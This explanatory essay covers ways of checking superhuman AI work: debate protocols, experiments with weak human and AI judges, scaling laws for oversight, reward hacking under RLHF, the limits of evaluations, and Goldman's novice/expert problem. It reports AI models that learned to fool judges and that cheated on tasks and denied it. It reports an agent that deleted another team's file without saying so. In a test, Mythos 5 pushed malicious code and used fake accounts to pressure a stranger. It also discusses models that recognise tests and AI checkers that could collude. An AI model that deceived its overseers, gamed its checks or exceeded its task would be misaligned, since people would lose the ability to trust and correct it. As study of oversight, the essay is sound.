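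Lechner and colleagues also construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn the truth, while cooperating debaters learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. These are worst cases, and real questions may be easier. But the theorem about PSPACE assumes that the debaters already know how to play perfectly, and Lechner and colleagues show that training may fail to teach them this.

### Flaws that neither side can find

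In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, a way for a dishonest debater to win even if the judge makes no errors. The debater breaks a false claim into many smaller claims, at least one of which must be false, but neither side can tell which one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that this strategy emerged in earlier experiments.

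Suppose Alice claims that RSA-896, a 270-digit number, is prime. She divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime without finding its factors, so he knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false. To win, he has to say which one. As the ranges get narrower, this amounts to factoring the number, which is far harder than running the quick test. Alice can make her claims without knowing where the divisor is either. The judge could run the quick test too, but would have no such shortcut on most difficult questions.

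Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can find a false step by working through the same steps, and the judge then examines only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against an opponent with an unlimited amount. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. For a legal contract, this could mean showing a person a few sentences instead of the whole document. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote one of their main theorems in Lean.

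For RSA-896, Alice would have to write out a search through more possible divisors than any computer could list. For many true claims, nobody could produce a complete argument of this kind. An expert's conclusion, for example, may rest on years of experience that the expert cannot spell out. The debaters must also predict what a human would decide about each step, because the real judge looks at so few of the steps.

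Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, again lets Alice divide a claim into parts, but Bob now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a part and argue that his probability is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate a flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA-896 example, Bob could give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. Together, these probabilities allow for one divisor somewhere, and Alice cannot show that any of them is too low unless she knows more about where it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using computing effort comparable to hers.

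Some correct arguments also lose. If a true conclusion needs all 1,000 parts to hold, Bob can lower the probability of each by a tenth of a percentage point and leave the conclusion in doubt. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one that small changes in these probabilities won't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to a programmer who supplies enough tests to make a program trustworthy even if no single test is decisive. When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim, so it gives up some completeness to keep its soundness.

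In the first version of their paper, a faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition. The mistake was in the part of the theory that defines which arguments people can safely accept.

### Experiments in which the judge lacks information

Nobody can yet test debate on a superintelligence, so researchers use judges who are at a disadvantage to the debaters. Many experiments create this disadvantage by hiding information, such as a document, from the judge. This is convenient, but debaters can make up for it by quoting the document, whereas a judge facing a superintelligence might have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

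Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters were search programs that could see the whole picture, and the judge was a program that saw only the few pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, but the liar had to name one false digit in advance, so the judge was choosing between two digits instead of ten. In a fairer comparison, where any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, the honest side won 74.4% of the time.

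In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people and weaker language models to judge debates about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate helped the judges, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that its advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. This suggests that some of the benefit came from the debaters quoting evidence.

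Two studies from October 2026 used human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models argue about who committed the crime in a detective story, before judges who had not read it. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative tactic such as needless length, professional-sounding jargon or logical fallacies. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 judges, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points.

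The researchers had kept only debates in which the manipulation changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so a typical attempt might have less effect. Speaking order had a larger effect, though nobody had intended it to. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% of judges who saw manipulation could say which side had used it, and those judges were less likely to vote for that side. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. This may mean that better instructions would help, or only that careful people mention evidence more often.

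Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people without expertise in ten scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about their topic. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was the false one half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

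Part of the improvement may have come from loosening false beliefs. Random guessing between two statements is right half the time, so a debate that left every judge guessing would also have raised accuracy from 41.3% towards 50%. Combining the votes of several judges and giving more weight to the confident ones did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards had no clear benefit. Carro and colleagues did not hide a text from the judges, but most of the questions depended on facts the judges didn't know, so the judges' disadvantage was still closer to missing information than to weaker reasoning.

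### Experiments in which the judge is less able

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems, using AI judges weaker than the debaters. The judges could see the whole problem, and debate helped them less, and less consistently, than in experiments where only the debaters could read the source text. Checking a superintelligence would be more like Kenton's tests, because people could read all of its work but would understand less of it than the system does.

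Elasky and colleagues studied what makes debate succeed in these conditions. A stronger model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In one of the five pairings, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the logic problems and the judge only 12.5%. Adding the critic, rather than letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed, clearly improved the verdicts in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

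In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. Where debate failed, judges did less checking of their own after seeing a critique. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the results fit the idea that an objection helps most when it gives the judge something to check, such as a counterexample.

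Carro and colleagues also tested AI models as judges on the same topics they gave to people. When the models started without planted beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority abandoned their view more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. Panels that mixed different models did better. Replacing a human judge with an AI model may therefore remove the benefit of debate.

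These studies tested whether debate helps judges assess models that have already been trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate during training. A Gemini model practised competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model judging its answers. When the judge saw only the answers, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. With a critic arguing against each answer, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters in subjects without known answers because nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

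The critic also learned to deceive the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, and acknowledge that a word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a real fault. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, so the gap in ability was modest. The model learned to deceive a weaker judge sooner, though an extra round of debate made up for this.

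A judge might fail because it is weak or because the system it judges is much stronger, and it would be useful to know which. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics, using other language models as judges and no critic. With one judge, the share of answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy held steady. Even the larger judge sometimes approved a clear explanation with wrong arithmetic, such as one that ended with 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

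How badly the judges were fooled depended more clearly on their initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones than on their lead over the model in training. This would be good news, because people can improve a judge even if they cannot slow down the prover. But Wang had only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to fully separate the two explanations. Almost all the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, so the experiment shows little about judges that are far behind the model.

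### What happens as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured oversight across a range of gaps in ability. Language models of different strengths played four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. The paper measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. In a single game rated this way, a player 400 points behind the opponent wins about one time in eleven.

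The study then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer's general ability were 400 points below that of the system it oversees:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after an argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
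| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These figures already assume the best use of intermediate overseers. People might trust one model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculate that the success rate falls further as the overseen system gets stronger.

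Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who chose between the two sides by tossing a coin would also be right half the time. More hopefully, on one set of questions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge. On another set, the strength of the debaters or the judge didn't make much difference. The debaters had also been told to oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The other games were simplified too, and many of the faults hidden in the code would have been obvious to a human programmer.

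*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what else would have to hold before a company could rely on debate. Its example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research by reporting false results. The argument for trusting it rests on four claims: that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The experiments with judges bear mainly on the second claim. The fourth limits where a company could use the method, because a research team can repeat a suspicious experiment but cannot undo a decision that has already caused serious harm.

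## Plans, designs and advice that no proof covers

Most of what people would want from a superintelligence can't be stated formally and proved. A chemist can write down exactly which atoms a drug contains, but whether it helps patients more than it harms them depends on how human bodies work, which nobody has axioms for. The success of an economic plan depends on what millions of people do after the government announces it. Moral advice depends on what matters in life, and people would have to agree on that before anyone could write it into a specification.

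People can still check such work by acting on it and seeing what happens. This is a good check only if faults appear soon and people can undo the damage.

### Four kinds of check

| How people could find a fault | Examples | When they would find it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick test | A program, a forecast due next week | Within minutes or days | Faults that the test does not trigger |
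| A slow or costly trial | A drug, a new material for aircraft | After months or years | Rare or delayed harm |
| Only an act that nobody can undo | A plan for reorganizing society, the release of a genetically modified insect | After the harm | What would have happened otherwise |
| No clear check | Philosophical or moral advice | Perhaps never | Whether the advice was right at all |

A programmer can run a piece of code in seconds and throw it away if it fails. A forecast takes longer to check, and the result is less informative. If a system gives a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one.

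Testing a drug takes years, however quickly an AI invents it. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. The company announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval, received a dose on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Researchers have to wait to see whether patients' lungs get worse, and a superintelligence could not speed that up. They also need many patients to detect rare side effects. A trial must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, and about 30,000 people for one that affects one in 10,000.

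A plan for a whole society is harder to try out. A government can pay everyone in one town a guaranteed income for two years and then stop, but one town is too small to show what the policy would do to prices and wages across the country. If the government adopts the policy everywhere, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Some actions also can't be undone. Once biologists release an insect carrying a gene that spreads through the wild population, they may have no way to remove the gene.

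No experiment can settle whether people should care as much about someone born in 500 years as about someone alive today, but people can check parts of an argument about it. If the premises and conclusion were written in formal language, a kernel could confirm that the conclusion follows, though careful people could disagree about the premises all their lives.

A single answer can need several kinds of check. A proposal for a vaccine might claim that the vaccine produces antibodies, that it protects people for ten years and that governments should make it compulsory. A laboratory can test the first claim in weeks, but the second takes ten years to test and the third is partly a moral question. People can therefore check some parts of an answer but not others, and a dishonest system would put its falsehoods in the parts they cannot check.

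### Reading a plan from a smarter system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if people cannot safely try a plan, they would also fail to find its faults by studying it. He is writing about what he calls pivotal acts, plans powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems.

Yudkowsky argues that no plan is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first. A much smarter system considers options that people have never thought of, so people cannot go through the alternatives themselves. Its plan also takes effect in the real world, which people only partly understand. And the plan is useful because the system knows something people don't, at the very least that these particular actions lead to the result they want. Without that knowledge, he concludes, people cannot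 work out all the consequences.

His best-known illustration is an air conditioner. If someone showed the correct design to people in the thirteenth century, they would not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on laws of physics that they had not discovered. A superintelligence might similarly exploit undiscovered facts about human minds, and people could read its whole strategy without seeing why it worked.

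The example is convincing about reading a design, but people in the thirteenth century could also have switched the machine on and felt the cold air. They would have known that it worked, but not why, and they would not have known all its other effects. Neither did the people who built refrigerators in the twentieth century. From the 1930s, manufacturers filled them with chlorofluorocarbons, gases that cooled well and seemed safe. Chemists did not warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, a danger nobody could have discovered by switching on a refrigerator.

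People could ask a second superintelligence to check the plan. Yudkowsky objects that the two systems could make a deal, in which the designer hides something in the plan that benefits the checker too, and the checker approves it. People would not notice, because only the checker is clever enough to find what the designer hid.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems could well take control from people permanently. But he thinks Yudkowsky's claim about checking is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development.

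He also argues that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research and demonstrating convincingly that unsafe systems are a risk, and that safety doesn't depend on one enormous plan. He expects early powerful systems to learn skills on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine them in large projects alongside people. By the time any system could design something as advanced as molecular machines, people would have had practice judging slightly less impressive work from earlier systems.

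Yudkowsky and Christiano partly apply different standards. Yudkowsky asks whether people could foresee all the effects of a plan, which they could not do for the steam engine either. Christiano asks whether they could tell good work from bad, which they often can. But his evidence comes from research and development, where engineers can usually build a design and test it. He concedes that people mostly solve technical problems by seeing what fails, and that this may not work for some of the biggest questions about alignment, because companies can sell useful AI products without answering them.

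Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger when people must accept or reject a single plan as a whole, and Christiano's is stronger when they can try the work piece by piece. The two men disagree about which kind of work the world will need, and experiments on checking cannot settle that disagreement.

### Which research could people evaluate?

Christiano and Leike most want to hand alignment research to AI systems. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) examines how much of that research people could evaluate. He considers systems about as good as the best human researchers, a far easier case than a superintelligence, and at first assumes that the systems are not plotting against anyone.

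Evaluation can go wrong in several ways. A system might flatter the evaluators by confirming what they already believe, or cheat, for example by getting round the tests its code should pass. Sometimes the evaluators cannot judge the result.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. The easiest kind to judge, which he calls "number go up" research, has a score, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text or how often it cheats on a set of tasks. Ordinary science is harder, because researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. They have done this well in physics and biology, because experiments can prove them wrong and because they can check mathematics. Disputes are harder to settle in fields such as neuroscience and economics, where experiments are harder to run.

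The hardest kind of work to check is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and predictions about the distant future. In alignment, they include theories of what an agent is, descriptions of how AI systems might become dangerous, and overall strategies for making them safe. People have a weak record of evaluating such work, and some disagreements last for generations.

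Researchers can test some claims about a training method but not others. Suppose an AI doing research reports that a method halves how often a certain model lies. Other researchers can train the model again and count the lies. If the AI also claims that the method will still work on models much smarter than people, they have no such model to test, so they can only judge whether the AI's reasons are good.

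Carlsmith argues that people may be less able to recognize good alignment research when an AI system writes it than when other people do, because they also know something about the human authors. A researcher usually has reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get things right, and may not have the same reason to believe it of an AI system. Researchers also disagree about which existing human work is any good.

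Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, because he thinks building systems as good as the best human alignment researchers will probably not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. People could first automate the experimental work, then use it to improve their methods for judging the conceptual work. Conceptual ideas can also become testable. He counts the 2018 proposal for AI debate as conceptual work, and researchers have since tested it in experiments with hundreds of human judges.

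He expects companies to work on the problem for their own reasons, since they also need ways to judge results before they can automate biology or product design. But he warns that their solutions may come too late, and that mistakes in most other fields would do less damage. Methods for judging conceptual work are also hard to test. Researchers can check whether a method leads people to the right answers in chemistry, but in philosophy they have no agreed answers to compare with.

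### When approval is the reward

People's mistakes in judging answers also affect what AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers and developers train it to produce answers that earn high ratings. This works well when the raters can recognize a good answer, but when they can't, training rewards the system for errors they miss.

Yudkowsky points out that human raters make systematic errors, which do more harm in training than random ones. If raters misjudge one answer in five at random, they still approve 80% of right answers and only 20% of wrong ones, so training favours right answers. But if raters never notice one kind of mistake, such as a reference to a study that does not exist, they may approve an answer containing it every time. Hiring a thousand more raters would not help if they all missed it too. Training strengthens whatever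 the raters approve, so the system can learn to make such mistakes without intending to deceive anyone.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems, and compared answers from before and after training. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

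Those models were much weaker than the ones in use in 2026, and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the present. But in the 2026 experiments by Wang and by Kenton and colleagues, which used AI judges in place of people, models again learned to write wrong answers that the judges accepted.

Developers can avoid the problem by rewarding results instead of approval, as they do when code has to pass tests. This is impractical for advice that takes ten years to prove right or wrong, and Carlsmith notes that such slow feedback is also scarce. A company that wanted a system to give good long-term advice would therefore be tempted to reward advice that sounded good.

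Results can also mislead when the system can influence how people measure them. A system that earns rewards when a camera shows a clean room could clean the room or put a picture in front of the camera. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful enough system would find ways to deceive or replace the people who give the rewards. Christiano largely accepts the underlying worry and doubts there is any reward that people would want an arbitrarily clever system to pursue as hard as it could. He is most optimistic about training in which the evaluator becomes smarter along with the system.

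### Evaluators who run out of tests

Evaluators already find it hard to measure what the best AI systems can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model can complete half the time. The estimate is reliable only if the model fails some of the tasks. If it completes nearly all of them, its time horizon is longer than the longest task, and METR has to extrapolate.

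According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), in January the newest models could already complete all but a few of the tasks. By March, the results depended more on how METR analysed them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models.

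Evaluators can write longer tasks, but they have to pay people to do them for comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates the cost for 50 new tasks that each take 32 hours. If two specialists attempt each task, the work takes 3,200 hours, and their pay could easily exceed a million dollars.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year. If the 50 tasks in the essay's example also became ten times longer, the specialists would need 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work by one person.

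METR also set tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. It also quotes METR's milder assessment that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

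METR's researchers can mark these designs with some confidence because they are still better than the models at designing tests. Once a model overtakes them, a low mark could mean that the design was bad or that the researchers failed to see why it was good. They could run the test that the design describes, but that would take longer than reading the design.

Measuring the effect of AI on AI research is harder still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,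 to avoid helping its competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the argument, because even those who could judge the redacted evidence cannot see it.

AI may also progress faster on checkable work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that verifiability is a matter of degree and that AI is only a couple of years behind on the harder-to-verify tasks. In one of his examples, experts and AI models scored more than a thousand conceptual arguments. The models' scores are moving closer to the experts', and if the trend since 2023 continued, the models would match human experts in the first half of 2028.

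That would be good evidence that AI systems can judge arguments as well as experts do. It could not show whether they judge better, because a model would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with the experts. If Todd is right about the trend, AI systems will soon produce more of the work that people find hardest to check.

### What people could delegate

People can delegate work and check the result when a test would expose the important faults before they do any harm. For example, they can ask a superintelligence to find a proof, a faster program to run on an isolated computer, or a list of molecules for a laboratory to try. The same applies to drugs if people are willing to wait for the trials. They should not let the system choose the test, because it could pick one that its work would pass.

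Other work is safer when done in small, reversible steps. A city could let a system set the traffic lights on ten streets for a month, compare journey times and accidents with similar streets, and then extend the scheme or reverse it. This protects the city only if harm appears within the month and somebody is measuring it. A trial of this length would not have exposed the problem with refrigerator gases.

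Reversing a step can also become harder over time. Five years later, the engineers who used to set the lights may have left and the old equipment may be gone. The city could then no longer manage without the system, even though nobody had decided to make the change permanent. To be able to switch back, it would have to keep paying for skills and equipment it hardly used.

Small steps also take time. If a plan has ten steps and people watch each one for six months, it takes five years. A company or country that skipped the trials would finish first, so competition gives everyone a reason to take bigger steps. Carlsmith worries about this in AI research, where AI systems could speed up the development of new models while people were still slow to make them safe. He thinks developers may have to hold back long enough to do the safety work.

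People have no adequate way to check some work. If a plan would change the whole world at once and nobody could undo it, they would have to either trust the system that wrote it or reject the plan. They can use moral advice more freely, as they would a philosopher's book, by considering the arguments and judging for themselves. But this protects them less if the system is much better than any philosopher at making weak arguments persuasive. If they followed its advice simply because the system is clever, they would be trusting it completely.

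The decision to trust a system is hard to delegate to that system. A company could ask a superintelligence to write the case for its own safety and then repeat every experiment in it. But as Carlsmith notes, somebody still has to combine the results into a judgement of the overall risk, and that is partly conceptual work. If the company accepted the system's judgement of that risk, it would be relying on the trust that the safety case was supposed to justify.

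## Judging the system when its answers cannot be checked

People who cannot test an answer can still ask whether its source is trustworthy, as patients do when they choose between two doctors who disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice, someone with no usable opinions on a subject, could make such a choice rationally. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople must trust experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman replies that a novice can lack those reasons and still have evidence that the expert has good ones.

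### Signs of a good expert

Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track record.

A novice who cannot follow most of what two experts argue can still notice when only one of them answers every objection. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of greater knowledge, and warns that a quick, smooth reply may only reflect good coaching. A superintelligence could probably answer every human objection whether its conclusion was true or false, so winning an argument with humans would be almost no evidence that it was right. Winning against an equally able critic who was trying to defeat it would be stronger evidence.

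Credentials depend on other experts' judgement, and no human examiner could mark a superintelligence on what it alone knows. Goldman also thinks novices can reasonably infer that proven experts pass on their abilities to the people they train. If a developer's earlier AI models behaved well, that is similar evidence for trusting its new one, but training can change a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

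Bias is often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research reports on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. People can see that an AI developer profits when customers trust its system, but no funding statement would list any goals the system itself has.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but calls his overall conclusion "decidedly mixed". A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, recommends giving up on the problem.

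### What a clean record proves

A novice can check an expert's record because some answers become easy to check later. In Goldman's example, only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An expert who repeatedly gets such questions right must have some knowledge that the novice lacks, especially if each question has so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely.

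Suppose people check 300 of a system's answers and find no errors. If the system got 1% of its answers wrong, independently of one another, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. People can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. In general, after n correct answers and no wrong ones,

upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence ≈ 3/n.

A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To show in this way that a system errs less than once in a million answers, people would have to check about three million answers and find no errors.

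The calculation applies only if the unchecked answers are of the same kind as the checked ones and the system behaves the same way when nobody checks. A clean record on 300 short proofs is weak evidence that the system will get a thousand-page argument right. People also tend to check the answers that are easiest to check, which are probably the ones the system is most likely to get right.

A random audit removes some of these problems. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, and experts then choose 300 at random and check them, however much time and money that takes. The system cannot confine its errors to the unchecked answers, because it has to give every answer before the experts choose which to check. If 100 of the answers are wrong, the audit has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if only one is wrong, the chance of finding it is 3%, so a system that lied only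 once, when it mattered most, would probably not be caught.

An audit also cannot include answers that nobody can check. A system that could recognize those answers could be dishonest only in them and still have a perfect record.

### Do systems behave the same way when tested?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In its written reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as part of the simulation.

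Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the case for the institute in a simulation without internet access. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

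Mythos 5's answers to direct questions were therefore a poor guide to its behavior during tasks. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, showed a similar gap. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier AISI study in which all five models tested cheated on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. Asking a superintelligent checker whether it would ever approve a false result might be equally uninformative.

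Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. A model's developer was a poor guide to its behavior here, since Anthropic made both Mythos 5 and the less capable Opus 4.8. The real difference between those two may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could handle before it finished.

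Newer Anthropic models did much better, and Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver an attack. But these models were also far more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but identified the purpose of the exercise 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

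Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might have attacked less often if it had believed the targets were real, though its instructions did not allow the attacks either way.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

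The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks if each task carried that risk independently. The test also covers only 25 scenarios, and a low score could again mean that a model recognized the test.

### When several systems agree

People could ask several AI systems to check the same result and accept it if every system approved. Goldman warns that agreement among experts is worthless if they just repeat one another. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes don't make the guru's opinion more credible.

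He makes this precise with probabilities. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and system A approves 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Its approval raises the chance that the claim is true to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If system B then approves too, the new odds are

9 × (chance that B approves a true claim that A approved) / (chance that B approves a false claim that A approved).

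If B has the same error rates as A and errs independently, the odds that the claim is true rise to 9 × 0.9/0.1 = 81, a chance of almost 99%. If B copies A, it approves every claim that A approved, true or false, so the odds stay at 9. Even if B sometimes disagrees with A, its agreement is useless when it is just as likely to join A in approving a false claim as a true one. In an intermediate case, where B approves 95% of the true claims that A approved and 60% of the false ones, the chance rises to only about 93%.

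David Coady disputes Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree* (2006), arguing that it is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could provide evidence if, for example, they had compared ten gurus before choosing one, because a large following would then suggest that the guru was reliable. Copies of an AI model did not choose the model they came from, so their agreement does not provide even this evidence.

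Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each model had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The errors of the larger and more accurate models overlapped strongly, even when different companies had built them. These models are now old, but the result suggests that greater accuracy does not necessarily make models' errors more independent.

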